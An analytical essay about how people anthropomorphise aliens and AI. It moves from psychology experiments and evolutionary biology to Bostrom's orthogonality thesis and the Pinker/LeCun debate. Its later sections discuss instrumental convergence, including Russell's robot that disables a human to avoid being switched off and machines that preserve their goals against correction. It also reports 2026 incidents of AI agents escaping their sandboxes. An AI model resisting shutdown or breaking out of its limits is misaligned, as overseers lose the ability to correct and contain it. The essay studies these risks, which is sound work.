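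The remaining students described "things that might live on another planet", which didn't have to be animals, and at first nobody asked them for a drawing. Fewer of these students produced creatures with standard senses and limbs, but 75 percent still did.

The improvement suggests that the word "animal" caused some of the conformity. Someone who draws a creature with no eyes, mouth or limbs might reasonably wonder whether it still counts as an animal. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* makes a similar objection to this whole line of research, arguing that the tasks themselves remind people of familiar examples. Its experiment used abstract shapes instead. Still, Birdsell's *Creative Cognition*, a study from Hirosaki University in Japan, used a similar drawing task and also found that people relied on what they already knew.

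People adapt familiar ideas more when they have a specific difference to think about. In another of Ward's experiments, 135 students designed tools for intelligent aliens, and about half of them learned that the aliens had no arms, legs or other appendages. These students were as likely as the rest to begin with a familiar tool, such as a hammer, but they adapted it to the user. 23 percent gave the tool a handle, compared with 73 percent of the other students, and 39 percent added a mouthpiece, which almost nobody else did.

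### God, Superman and a computer called Uncomp

Ward's students were inventing bodies and tools, so his results apply to minds only by analogy. Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, addressed minds more directly by studying how people think about God, whom Western theology describes as fundamentally unlike a human. They gave university students a questionnaire and asked them to assume that God exists. Of the 18 who completed it and did the main task, 17 agreed that God knows everything, and 17 agreed that God can do several mental activities at once.

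In the main task, the students listened to short stories. In one, a boy swimming in a river gets his leg caught between two rocks and prays. God is answering another prayer in another part of the world, but before long he pushes one of the rocks aside. The students then judged whether certain statements had been in the story. One was that God had just finished answering another prayer when he helped the boy. This was not in the story, and a God who can do several things at once would not have to finish answering one prayer before answering another. Students wrongly accepted statements of this kind 61 percent of the time, although they answered 86 percent of the ordinary questions about the plot correctly.

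Another 13 students retold some of the stories in their own words, and 12 of them added human limits to God at least once. In one story, a jet lands near two singing birds, so loudly that the birds can't hear each other. One student wrote instead that the noise kept God from hearing the birds.

Barrett and Keil also replaced God with Uncomp, an imaginary supercomputer of the year 4093. Its microscopic sensors cover every square centimetre of the Earth. It never moves, has no central processor and can do many things at once. Fifteen students heard this description twice and took a quiz on it, and 14 of them got every answer right. They still judged only 49 percent of the statements about Uncomp's limits correctly, compared with 39 percent for God. Some students remembered Uncomp moving about, even though they had confirmed minutes earlier that it couldn't.

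Yudkowsky relies on this result in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He concludes that people who consciously believe an AI is unlike a human still picture it as humanlike, and he calls the bias "insidious" because it works without intention or awareness. That fairly describes what happened with Uncomp, but the human traits the students added were limits on movement, attention and the senses. The experiment didn't test whether they would expect Uncomp to feel resentment or want power. It would have been a poor test of that, since Uncomp was described as having a program for emotions and another for ethics.

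His summary also leaves out the condition in which the effect nearly disappeared. In a follow-up, 81 students had the printed stories in front of them and no time limit. Barrett and Keil scored each student's answers about the main character's limits relative to the same student's answers about the plot, with 100 percent meaning that the student did equally well on both. Students who read about God averaged 62 percent, those asked to think of God as "radically different from a human" averaged 56 percent, and those who read about Superman averaged 46 percent. But students averaged 92 percent when the stories were about Mog, Beebo and Swek, invented beings whose unusual powers were listed on a sheet they could consult.

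Yudkowsky said that people can't stop anthropomorphizing by an act of will, and the failure of the "radically different" instruction supports him. The result for Mog, Beebo and Swek shows that people can still reason correctly about a strange agent if they have time and a list of how it differs from us. Ward's students managed something similar once they knew that their aliens had no hands. Both results support the economist among Yudkowsky's readers who thought that a general warning against assuming aliens are like us was weak advice. A list of specific differences is more useful, but writing one requires enough knowledge of the alien or the AI.

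### Did the stories cause the mistake?

Barrett later argued that people make these errors because an all-present God is hard to think about, so they fall back on a simpler, humanlike one when they have to think quickly. Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, points out that students with the text in front of them and no time limit did about as badly when the stories were about God. He attributes the errors to the wording of the story, which says that *though* God was answering another prayer, he helped the boy *before long*. "Though" makes sense only if answering one prayer gets in the way of answering another, so on this view the students inferred God's human limits from the wording.

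One student's retelling fits this explanation rather well. The student said the story "suggests that God cannot listen to more than one prayer at a time" and compared God to Santa Claus delivering toys. The student had noticed the human limit and thought the author had put it there.

Westh's explanation can also account for Mog, Beebo and Swek, because the sheet describing them gave students a strong reason to ignore the hints in the stories. It explains the difference between God and Uncomp less well, because they appeared in almost the same stories, though students had also just heard a long description of Uncomp. Westh proposed repeating the experiment without the suggestive words. He expected fewer errors, but still some, because he suspected that storytelling itself encourages people to imagine humanlike characters. If he is right, the bias should be strong in science fiction and weaker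 when someone reads a technical description of a machine.

Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Embodied God*, used single sentences rather than stories. They asked 127 Christian adults recruited in America to judge, as quickly and accurately as they could, whether each sentence was true or false according to Christian teaching. In some sentences, doctrine conflicted with ordinary assumptions about people. For example, "God is at my church when He is not at other churches" is false in theology but would be true of any human visitor. Participants were slower and less accurate on these sentences than on those where doctrine and intuition agreed. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced "God" with "my priest" in many of the sentences and the difference disappeared, so awkward phrasing probably didn't cause it.

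The intuition interfered with people's answers, but they usually still answered correctly. In a small preregistered replication with 19 students, participants got 88 to 90 percent of the conflicting sentences right, compared with 95 to 97 percent of the others. Hoogeveen and van Elk warn in *Advancing the Cognitive Science of Religion through Replication and Open Science* that many findings in this field are still preliminary. This one has at least been replicated, and it suggests a milder bias than Barrett and Keil's story task does.

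*Representations of God's Mind* (2016), a review of the wider research, finds the same split between what adults say about God and how they respond when nobody asks them directly. It also finds that children's explicit ideas often resemble adults' unspoken ones. For example, Barlev and colleagues cite work in which children under five who thought their mother's knowledge was limited also believed this of God's.

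People differ in how much they humanise God. In *Theories of God*, Shtulman and Rattner (2018) asked 275 students, 42 percent of them atheists, which of twelve human traits God has. Some chose none and some all twelve. On average they accepted 2.4 of the four mental traits (dreaming, seeing, talking and thinking) but fewer than one of the four biological traits, such as eating and sneezing. The questions were direct, so for many students a humanlike mind was an open belief about God rather than a slip. People who give an alien a strange body and a familiar mind follow the same pattern.

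Religious practice doesn't have a simple effect on the bias either. For *Relations between Gauḍīya Vaiṣṇava Devotional Practices and Implicit and Explicit Anthropomorphic Reasoning*, Chilcott gave a story task to 184 devotees of Krishna in West Bengal. He predicted that those who did more to cultivate a personal relationship with the god would unconsciously humanise the god more, but the results contradicted his prediction.

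### Is an angry face the same everywhere?

Yudkowsky supports his account of empathic inference by claiming in *Humans in Funny Suits* that people in every known culture show joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise with the same expressions. He bets that the next alien or AI to get angry on screen will show the human expression for anger. The claim about expressions comes from research associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman, who tested people in New Guinea with little exposure to Western media.

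Later work has made the claim look too strong. In 2016 Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea tended to see anger and threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners usually take for fear. But in 2021 Alan Cowen and colleagues used machine learning to analyse six million videos from 144 countries, and found that 16 kinds of facial expression occurred in broadly similar situations around the world. Expressions seem to overlap a good deal between cultures without being identical.

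Yudkowsky's argument can still hold, because it depends on humans sharing emotions, and people may feel the same fear but show it differently. However, the disagreement over gasping faces suggests that reading other people's feelings across cultures is harder than he implies. His bet is safe whichever theory of emotion is right, because human actors play most screen aliens and many screen AIs. For example, Hugo Weaving plays Agent Smith, who shows disgust in *The Matrix*.

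### Motives

Most of these experiments measure imagined bodies, or limits on attention and knowledge. The dispute about AI is mainly over motives, which an early experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel addressed more directly. In 1944 they showed 34 students a short animated film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle, and asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described it almost entirely as geometry, while most of the others described the shapes as people. In one account, a man has arranged to meet a girl and she arrives with another man. This story, with its two males and a female, is close to the plot of a pulp cover.

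However, the students knew they were watching a cartoon and probably didn't believe that triangles get jealous. Heider and Simmel had also designed the movements to look like a story. The film shows how readily people use human motives to describe behaviour, but a person can describe a triangle as a bully without using that description to predict what it will do.

People asked directly about machines can be much more restrained about humanising them. In a survey that Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published in 2007, more than 2,000 people compared the minds of thirteen characters, including a baby, a chimpanzee, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Respondents gave the robot some ability to plan and think, but almost no capacity for hunger, fear, rage or desire. They gave God little of that capacity either. This is evidence against the idea that people automatically attribute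 human passions to any intelligent thing. But Kismet could not hold a conversation as today's language models can, and Barrett and Keil distrusted direct questions because their subjects gave nonhuman answers about God in a questionnaire and then humanised him in the stories.

Barrett and Keil left open whether people model every agent on a human or only the agents they understand poorly. Their method could be adapted to test this for motives. Readers might learn that Yudkowsky's traffic-control AI has no emotions and no concern for itself, and then read his story about the person who removes some of its memory. Later they would say whether the story had mentioned the AI being angry or trying to punish that person. To meet Westh's objection, the story would have to avoid any wording that hinted at revenge. If many readers still remembered an angry machine, the result would support Yudkowsky's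 claim much better than Uncomp does.

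## What evolutionary biology says about humanlike aliens

The students who drew aliens with eyes and legs for Thomas Ward did so out of habit, but they may have been right. Some biologists think animals on other planets would have eyes and legs too. Other people, such as Yudkowsky, expect very little resemblance. No one has observed alien life, so both sides argue from life on Earth.

Most of this argument has been about aliens' bodies. What they would want is a separate question, because a creature with six legs and no face could still share human drives such as hunger.

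### Simpson and Bieri

The American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued against humanlike aliens in "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids", published in *Science* in 1964. Radio astronomers had recently begun to listen for other civilisations, and Simpson thought that they and some of his fellow biologists were too enthusiastic. He accepted that many planets probably have life, because the universe is so large, but denied that we could infer what had happened on any of them from the history of life on Earth. The Cambridge palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris (2003) summarises the paper respectfully in *The non-prevalence of humanoids?*, though he disagrees with it.

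In Simpson's view, every species results from a long chain of particular events. "If the causal chain had been different, Homo sapiens would not exist," he wrote, in a passage that the astronomer David Darling quotes. The astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, agrees and adds that no extinct species has ever evolved a second time. This is good evidence that we won't meet our own species on another planet, though hardly anyone expects to. It's weaker evidence against finding a creature with a head, two arms and two legs, since many different species could fit that description.

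Later the same year, the American biologist Robert Bieri took the opposite view in *Huminoids on Other Planets?* (1964). He thought that intelligent beings elsewhere would probably look a great deal like us. According to an article on the website Sacred Texts, part of his argument was that only carbon and the high-energy phosphate bond can supply the energy a living system needs to copy itself. If so, *Star Trek*'s silicon-based Horta is impossible. But this is weak support for humanlike aliens, because oak trees and jellyfish use carbon and phosphate too.

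A more recent essay, Skeptic's *Family Resemblance*, goes further and concludes that intelligent aliens would look surprisingly familiar, though it admits that Earth is a sample of one. It argues that an animal travelling in one direction moves most efficiently if its left and right sides match, that the senses and brain tend to collect at the front because the front meets everything first, and that building machines requires something that can grip and manipulate objects. Even if every step is right, the argument doesn't show that aliens would look human, because a lobster also has matching sides, eyes at the front and claws that grip.

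### Dolphins, wolves and squid

Conway Morris relies on convergent evolution, in which distantly related lineages separately evolve similar features. His examples include the streamlined bodies of dolphins, tuna and ichthyosaurs, a group of extinct marine reptiles, according to Hot Air's *What do aliens look like?* (2016). Sabre teeth appeared in both marsupials and cats. Ants farm and wage war, though their compound eyes and jointed skeletons make them look like the aliens of science fiction. Conway Morris reasons that if unrelated animals on Earth keep evolving the same solutions, animals elsewhere should evolve them too. His book *Life's Solution*, which contains his chapter on Simpson, is subtitled "Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe".

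The biologist PZ Myers attacked this argument in a talk published as Freethought Blogs' *A Skeptical Look at Aliens* (2011). He accepted that convergence happens. The thylacine, a marsupial predator from Australia, looked a lot like a wolf, but both started as four-legged mammals with a jaw full of teeth. Humans walk on two legs because our ancestors had only four limbs, and once the front pair had specialised in something else, two were left for walking. Bipeds are extremely rare among animals without four-limbed ancestors. The closest example Myers could think of among invertebrates was the praying mantis, which holds itself upright but walks on four legs.

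Myers also compared fish with squid. Both are torpedo-shaped, as physics requires of a fast swimmer, and both have to catch prey without pushing it away on a wave of water. A bony fish opens its jaws and flares its gill covers, which sucks in water and prey together. A squid shoots out two tentacles to grab its prey. The squid's eyes are halfway along its body, and it has arms where a fish has a face. Myers concluded that the same problem can have very different solutions, depending on the body an animal inherits. He conceded that if a primitive primate somehow colonised another planet, its intelligent descendants would probably look vaguely humanoid. *Star Trek* eventually gave a similar explanation for its own aliens.

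Lineweaver thinks that even the most impressive convergences on Earth are less independent than they look. By his rough estimate, the many lineages that biologists often describe as evolving eyes separately had shared ancestors for about 3,500 million years and been separate for only about 500 million. When they split, they already had light-sensitive proteins and the same genetic machinery for building bodies. He compares them to inventors who use the same tools and materials in the same workshop, whereas an alien would have had a different workshop. Lineweaver also points out that heads, which Bieri's successors treat as a natural result of moving forwards, evolved only once, and that plants and fungi don't have them. He admits that the first animals with heads may have prevented others from evolving them, though this would be hard to prove.

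The Cambridge zoologist Arik Kershenbaum answered the objection about shared ancestry in Quanta Magazine's *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien* (2021). The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was "a little slime ball", and nearly every animal alive is descended from it. If ancestry explained why humans and octopuses are intelligent, Kershenbaum argued, most other animals would be intelligent too. His argument shows that the shared inheritance isn't enough to produce intelligence, but humans and octopuses may still have needed it, and an alien wouldn't have it.

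Kershenbaum has a better answer for wings. An animal that needs to move through air or water can jump, float or generate lift with a wing, and there are few other possibilities on any planet. Flight evolved four times on Earth, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, but his argument depends on physics, so it would work even if flight had evolved only once. Nobody has a similar argument for two arms and two legs. Kershenbaum says we have four limbs only because a fish with four fins crawled out of the sea almost 400 million years ago, and that we could easily have had six or eight.

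A useful way of life may also go unused. Why Evolution Is True's *Does evolutionary convergence prove God?* (2011) gives the example of grass-eating snakes, which have never evolved even though grass is plentiful and snakes have existed for about 125 million years. Replying that there must have been no real opening for such a snake makes it impossible to test the claim that evolution fills available openings.

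Richard Dawkins took a position between these extremes in an exchange with the writer Michael Shermer in Scientific American. He pointed out that with so many planets, there would be millions or even billions of humanoid species if humanoids were anywhere near inevitable. He guessed that they were fairly improbable but not vanishingly rare. A few humanoid species in the universe wouldn't make it plausible that the heroes of film and television meet humanoids nearly everywhere they go.

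### Does anything else become as clever as we are?

A humanlike way of thinking might evolve in a body nothing like ours. The astronomer Carl Sagan said he was looking for the "functional equivalent of humans", meaning any creature that could build a radio telescope. Sagan and Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for aliens in 1960, thought the fossil record showed a general trend towards larger brains.

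Lineweaver replied that anyone can find such a trend by starting with an extreme animal and looking backwards. Elephants have long noses, and their ancestors' noses get shorter the further back one goes, but this doesn't mean that life in general is evolving towards trunks. In most of the groups that split off from the human line, brains stayed about the same size relative to the body. Dolphins are an exception. They have had large brains for about 20 million years, but they live underwater without hands and haven't built anything like a telescope.

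The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that if intelligence were like eyes or hinged legs, it would have evolved repeatedly. According to the California Academy of Sciences, Drake replied that some species has to be first. That is a fair reply, because the first technological species on any planet would find itself alone, but it isn't a reason to expect that another will evolve.

### Universal and parochial features

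The reproductive biologist Jack Cohen had a method for deciding which features of life on Earth to expect elsewhere. He gave a talk on the possibility of life on other planets more than 300 times, mostly in schools, and advised novelists including Larry Niven and Anne McCaffrey on their creatures. He and the mathematician Ian Stewart later developed his ideas in *Evolving the Alien* (2002).

Cohen called a feature universal if it solves a problem that is likely to come up anywhere, and he looked for features that had evolved separately in very different creatures. A parochial feature appears in only one small part of the evolutionary tree. PSFG's *Professor Jack Cohen* (2016), a science fiction group's report of a talk he gave in 1994, lists flight, photosynthesis and joints as universal. His parochial examples include the human throat, where food and air cross paths and a small flap has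 to keep them apart. Cohen thought intelligence was universal but self-awareness might not be. He doubted that even vertebrates would reappear if evolution on Earth started again, and he objected to the humanlike form of little green men.

By this method, eyes are universal, but having exactly two of them above a nose is parochial. Hinged legs also count as universal, because any animal with stiff legs needs to bend them somewhere, and insects and vertebrates evolved the hinges separately. The human knee, a single hinge between thigh and shin, is parochial because we inherited it from our four-limbed ancestors.

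Sexual desire is harder to classify. The biochemist Nick Lane, in *The Beyond Annual Lecture, Arizona State University* (2016), argued that biologists can predict something about aliens from the deep similarities among complex living things on Earth, all of which are sexual. But plants, fungi and animals probably inherited sex from a common ancestor, so by Cohen's method it counts as one example. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) lists sexual reproduction among several evolutionary steps, some of which may have been extraordinarily improbable. Kershenbaum suspects that complex life needs some way of shuffling inherited information, but he said in Nautilus' *Life Beyond Human Has to Play by the Rules* (2021) that biologists are "a bit stumped" about how aliens would reproduce. Even sexual aliens might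 not feel desire, which is useful to animals that have to find a partner and persuade it to mate, but not to oak trees, which release their pollen into the wind.

Parental care has a better claim to be universal, since birds, mammals, some fish and some insects evolved it separately. Kershenbaum expects it wherever there is sex, according to Smithsonian Associates. That seems too strong, because oysters release their eggs into the sea and leave them there. Some animals on Earth even eat their own young, according to the publisher's description of Cohen and Stewart's book, which appears on TV Tropes. It is therefore reasonable to imagine aliens that care for their young, like the Horta in *Star Trek*, but not to assume that all aliens would.

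Cohen's method doesn't avoid Lineweaver's objection, since all the separate examples still come from one planet. It also leaves room for disagreement about how general a feature is. According to a review by Bortz, Cohen and Stewart considered creatures like those in the *Star Wars* bar the least likely kind of alien intelligence. Kershenbaum, asked about the same bar, said that the costumes reflected a film budget but that we would probably recognise an alien's legs or arms by what they did, whatever their shape or number.

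### What natural selection says about motives

In 2017 Samuel Levin and colleagues at Oxford argued in "Darwin's Aliens" that any complex alien must be a product of natural selection. Selection needs only a population whose members vary, pass on their differences and leave more or fewer descendants because of them. It doesn't need DNA or a planet like Earth. Without selection, nobody knows how anything could acquire organs suited to a purpose, unless something that evolved designed it. Levin told Live Science, in *What Darwin Can Tell Us About Aliens*, that living things are recognisable because they appear to be "trying to do things".

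Levin and his colleagues also considered how complex bodies arise. The cells in a human hand don't pass their genes to the next generation themselves, but they help sperm or egg cells that carry the same genes. Worker ants forgo reproduction to help their mother, the queen, for a similar reason. They predict that complex aliens will likewise consist of smaller units whose ancestors once lived independently, and that something will prevent conflict between those units.

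This argument avoids much of the one-planet problem because it starts from the theory of selection instead of a count of Earth's animals. But we can infer very little from it about what an alien would feel or want, because an oak tree also looks as if it is trying to survive and reproduce.

In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020), Kershenbaum goes further by considering the problems a moving animal has to solve, focusing on what animals do rather than how they look. "We move because we must, not because we can," he writes, in a passage quoted on the bookseller NHBS's page for the book. Living things need energy. Where it is unevenly spread, they have to go and find it, and some will get it by eating others. On any planet, an animal that ignored its need for food or did nothing to avoid being eaten would leave fewer descendants. Something like hunger and fear should therefore be common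 among mobile aliens, at least as behaviour. They might not feel hunger as we do, though, because selection acts on a feeling only through what it makes the animal do.

He also expects cooperation, since two animals on any planet may do better together than apart, and game theory, the mathematics of such choices, applies everywhere. But he is less sure about care for kin. On Earth, animals help their relatives largely because relatives share genes, so a gene for helping can spread when the relatives who are helped also carry it. Even a motive as basic to humans as love for a sister could therefore depend on how heredity works here. Aliens might pass on their characteristics quite differently, and Quanta Magazine reports that he concedes their social lives might be completely different as a result.

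If aliens do live in groups, they may share more of our drives than the critics allow. The NHBS reviewer takes Kershenbaum's argument to mean that we shouldn't be surprised if aliens have dominance hierarchies and exchange favours. Yudkowsky attributed human resentment of the powerful to our ancestors' tribal politics, and a social alien species could have had politics too. Social animals in general would then be motivated to seek status. An intelligent species whose members lived alone, as most octopuses do, would have less reason to seek it.

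Kershenbaum's predictions are more doubtful when they concern more humanlike traits. He thinks that aliens able to build a radio telescope would probably have art and literature, because their ancestors would have needed songs and stories to hold their groups together. He acknowledged that aliens could have the telescopes without the literature, and the psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that even human music is an evolutionary accident. Kershenbaum also told Nautilus that technological civilisations would probably have outgrown the fear of domination, which he blamed on 1950s science fiction. This expectation is odd, since his own book uses game theory to predict conflict as well as cooperation.

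### The monster's ancestors

Kershenbaum tests an imagined creature by asking how it could have evolved. He applied this test to *The Black Cloud*, Fred Hoyle's novel about an immensely intelligent cloud of gas in space. Great intelligence might well be useful to such a cloud, but Kershenbaum couldn't see what a slightly less intelligent cloud would have been like, or why being cleverer would have helped it. Very strange aliens can fail the test as well as very human ones.

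The bug-eyed monster on the magazine cover fails the test too. If its species reproduces sexually, its ancestors needed to be attracted to one another. Those that preferred another species would have left fewer offspring, and an attraction to women could not have evolved on a planet without them. Farmer's and Butler's aliens pass because mating with humans gives them descendants.

Animals do sometimes desire the wrong thing. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny with small bumps on the glass, like a very large female beetle. An alien could make a similar mistake about a human, but only if the human resembled its usual mate, and a woman doesn't look much like the mate of a giant insect-like alien.

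An alien's lust for humans therefore remains as implausible as Yudkowsky said. It would be much easier to explain a monster that carried someone off to eat or ran away when the hero fired at it, and perhaps one that brought a companion to help. These predictions all assume a creature whose ancestors had to survive and reproduce, which is why Bostrom thinks a machine could be stranger than any alien.

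## From alien minds to artificial minds

Near the start of *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom introduces his argument about machines by quoting Yudkowsky's passage about the magazine-cover monster and the torn dress. He uses it to show how readily people see human motives where there are none. His own examples are drivers who say that the car didn't want to start and people at a vending machine who say that it is taking a long time to think about their hot chocolate.

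Bostrom repeated his comparison between aliens and machines in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In an article adapted from the book and excerpted in Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintellligent machines* (2014), he made the space alien green and scaly. Milan's *General artificial intelligences will be aliens* quotes another passage, in which Bostrom saw no reason to expect love, hate or pride in a typical AI. He thought these feelings were complicated adaptations that would take engineers great trouble and expense to recreate.

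Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the covers in the 2025 supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, pointing out that none showed a man carrying off a scantily clad giant bug. They suggest that the artist would have found it absurd for an alien to want to mate with a pine tree or a bag of pasta, but didn't see a woman as an equally odd choice.

By 2025 the covers served a different purpose. In his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky had used them to warn people not to trust a machine merely because they would behave well in its place. Bostrom had used the passage to prepare readers for a general claim about intelligence and goals. The supplement uses it to illustrate one of two opposite mistakes, the other being to treat an AI as a mere machine.

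### Bostrom's inference

Bostrom asks readers to picture a space containing every possible mind. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but in this space they are close neighbours, because their brains are nearly identical. An evolved alien would be further away, and a machine could be further still. He doesn't number the steps of his argument, but they come to this:

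1. Evolution tends to produce certain motives, so an intelligent alien would probably share some of ours, such as a concern with food, injury or offspring.
2. A machine need not have evolved, so it need not have acquired these motives as an alien would.
3. Intelligence doesn't produce these motives by itself.
4. An intelligent machine therefore need not share any of our final goals.

The biology of animals that move gives some support to the claim that aliens would have something in common with us, at least hunger and fear. Bostrom's conclusion doesn't depend on that claim, because a machine could be just as strange even if aliens shared nothing with us.

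A program that somebody writes from scratch lacks the relevant history, but Bostrom allows for exceptions. A detailed computer copy of a human brain might inherit the motives of the person it came from, though the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. A machine trained on human writing may be another exception.

Machines could also acquire an evolutionary history of their own. *The Selfish Machine* describes optimists who argue that an alien intelligence that evolved in a distant galaxy might threaten us, but one that we made would not. This argument assumes that nothing like natural selection acts on machines, but selection could act on software that people copy and modify. If people choose which copies survive, they may favour obedient ones, as dog breeders did. If the programs copy themselves without supervision, those best at spreading will become common.

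The comparison with aliens doesn't support the claim that intelligence doesn't produce motives. An alien that built a spaceship would be both evolved and intelligent, so if it valued its own life, we couldn't tell whether evolution or intelligence was the reason. Some people believe that any sufficiently intelligent being would come to value knowledge, or would see that it ought to be kind. Bostrom needs a separate argument to answer them, which the orthogonality thesis is meant to provide.

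### Can a very intelligent being want anything at all?

Bostrom claims that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This definition makes his claim much easier to accept, since a machine can be very good at finding means whatever its ends are.

Bostrom gives several reasons why even a very intelligent machine might not discover what is truly good and then want it. The first draws on the philosopher David Hume's view that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth without being moved to act on it. Because Hume's theory is disputed, Bostrom adds other reasons that don't depend on it. The machine might have a desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without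 ever forming those beliefs. It might even work without anything we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

Bostrom also considers a man invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his own pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the slightest discomfort on a Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom, who worries about brilliant planners with bizarre goals, replies that the man could still be one. People may define true rationality to include caring about the right things, but that definition won't help them predict what the planner does.

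Bostrom admits some limits to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. A more important limit is that the thesis concerns which minds are possible, and doesn't show which of them engineers will build.

To address likelihood, Bostrom adds that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would be easier to build than one with human values. This is plausible if programmers have to write the goal down, because nobody has managed to write down human values. It is less obvious when a machine's behaviour comes from training, because its developers don't write down its goals.

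### The critique as reassurance

The psychologist Steven Pinker also accuses people of imagining AI in their own image, but he concludes that they should worry less. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) complains that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Like Bostrom, he starts from the premise that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. He argues that despots and serial killers exist because natural selection shaped the brains of a particular primate, and that a computer has no such ancestry.

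Pinker finds it telling that many prophets of technology never consider that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate. He probably meant this as a joke at their expense. Taken literally, the suggestion replaces one human psychology with another, and there is no more reason to expect a machine to resemble a peaceful woman than an aggressive man.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, made a similar case in 2019 in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They argued that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. People tend to associate the two, they said, because clever individuals among our ancestors could use their intelligence to gain status and mates, but other intelligent animals don't fit that pattern. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative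 groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live largely alone. Zador and LeCun concluded that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* reports another of LeCun's examples, that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss.

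This is good evidence that a being can be intelligent without loving power. But a machine that doesn't inherit our love of power doesn't inherit our kindness either. Pinker expected engineers to make up for this by building in safeguards, as they do for food processors and table saws. He wrote that they would have plenty of time because AI was progressing so slowly, but it has since progressed faster than he expected.

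LeCun has remained confident despite the faster progress. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he dismisses a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their limits, including one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed the sandboxes meant to confine them, which he called leaky and horribly designed. Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean site iNews24 that LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction in Seoul on 12 October 2026.

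If LeCun is right about the agents, they broke into another company's systems without any urge to dominate. His explanation supports his view of their motives, but it makes their lack of such an urge less reassuring. The break-in also counts against Pinker's comparison with table saws, because the safeguards that engineers at a leading company had built didn't work.

Pinker returned to the subject in the autumn of 2026, after the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), accepting that AI has real dangers but warning that "doomerism" might do more harm than good. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that he had only proposed a debate because California law didn't allow him to propose a duel. In November Pinker published a longer article, *Will We All Go Together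 When We Go?* (2026), on the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

### Fetching the coffee

Bostrom argues against the claim that machines won't want power, saying they may need it to achieve their goals. He lists five things that would help an agent with almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping the goals it has, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate pi will calculate more digits if nobody switches it off or gives it another task, and it will calculate faster with more computers. This idea, called instrumental convergence, doesn't require the machine to enjoy being alive or in charge.

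The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made much the same case in 2008, calling these tendencies "basic AI drives". Bostrom dropped the word "drive" because it suggests a human psychological urge, which willpower might resist.

Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, put the argument to LeCun and Zador after their article appeared. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces their exchange. Russell described a robot in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions to earn rewards. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

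Suppose that the coffee is worth 1 point and that the human will switch the robot off with probability *p*. If the robot ignores the button, it can expect 1 − *p* points. If it presses the button, and pressing loses it no points, it gets the full point. Pressing is better whenever *p* is greater than zero, even if it is only one in a million. Russell emphasised that he had not given the robot any hatred or survival instinct.

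Zador objected that killing people is risky because they retaliate, or might build other robots to protect themselves. LeCun's main objection was that any sensible designer would include a penalty for harming people. Both objections can be modeled by subtracting points for pressing the button. If the robot loses *c* points by pressing it, it can expect 1 − *c* and will press only when *p*, its chance of being switched off, is greater than *c*. If that chance is one in a hundred, a penalty of just over a hundredth of a point is enough to keep the human safe.

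LeCun compared leaving out such a penalty to building a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid. He is clearly right about the toy problem. But a robot in the real world could do harm in countless ways, and Richard Mallah, who joined the discussion, doubted that designers could add a penalty for each. He also thought companies would rush to make money from the machines before making them safe.

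LeCun and Russell used Facebook as a test case. LeCun said the company had stopped choosing posts to maximise clicks some years earlier, which he took as proof that people can correct a bad objective when they notice it. Russell took it as proof that intelligent people had put the wrong objective into a system used by billions. Both were right about what had happened, but they disagreed about whether people would get a second chance with a much more capable machine. Bostrom's list gives a reason for doubt. Facebook's software did not try to prevent the correction, but a machine that acts to preserve its current goals would.

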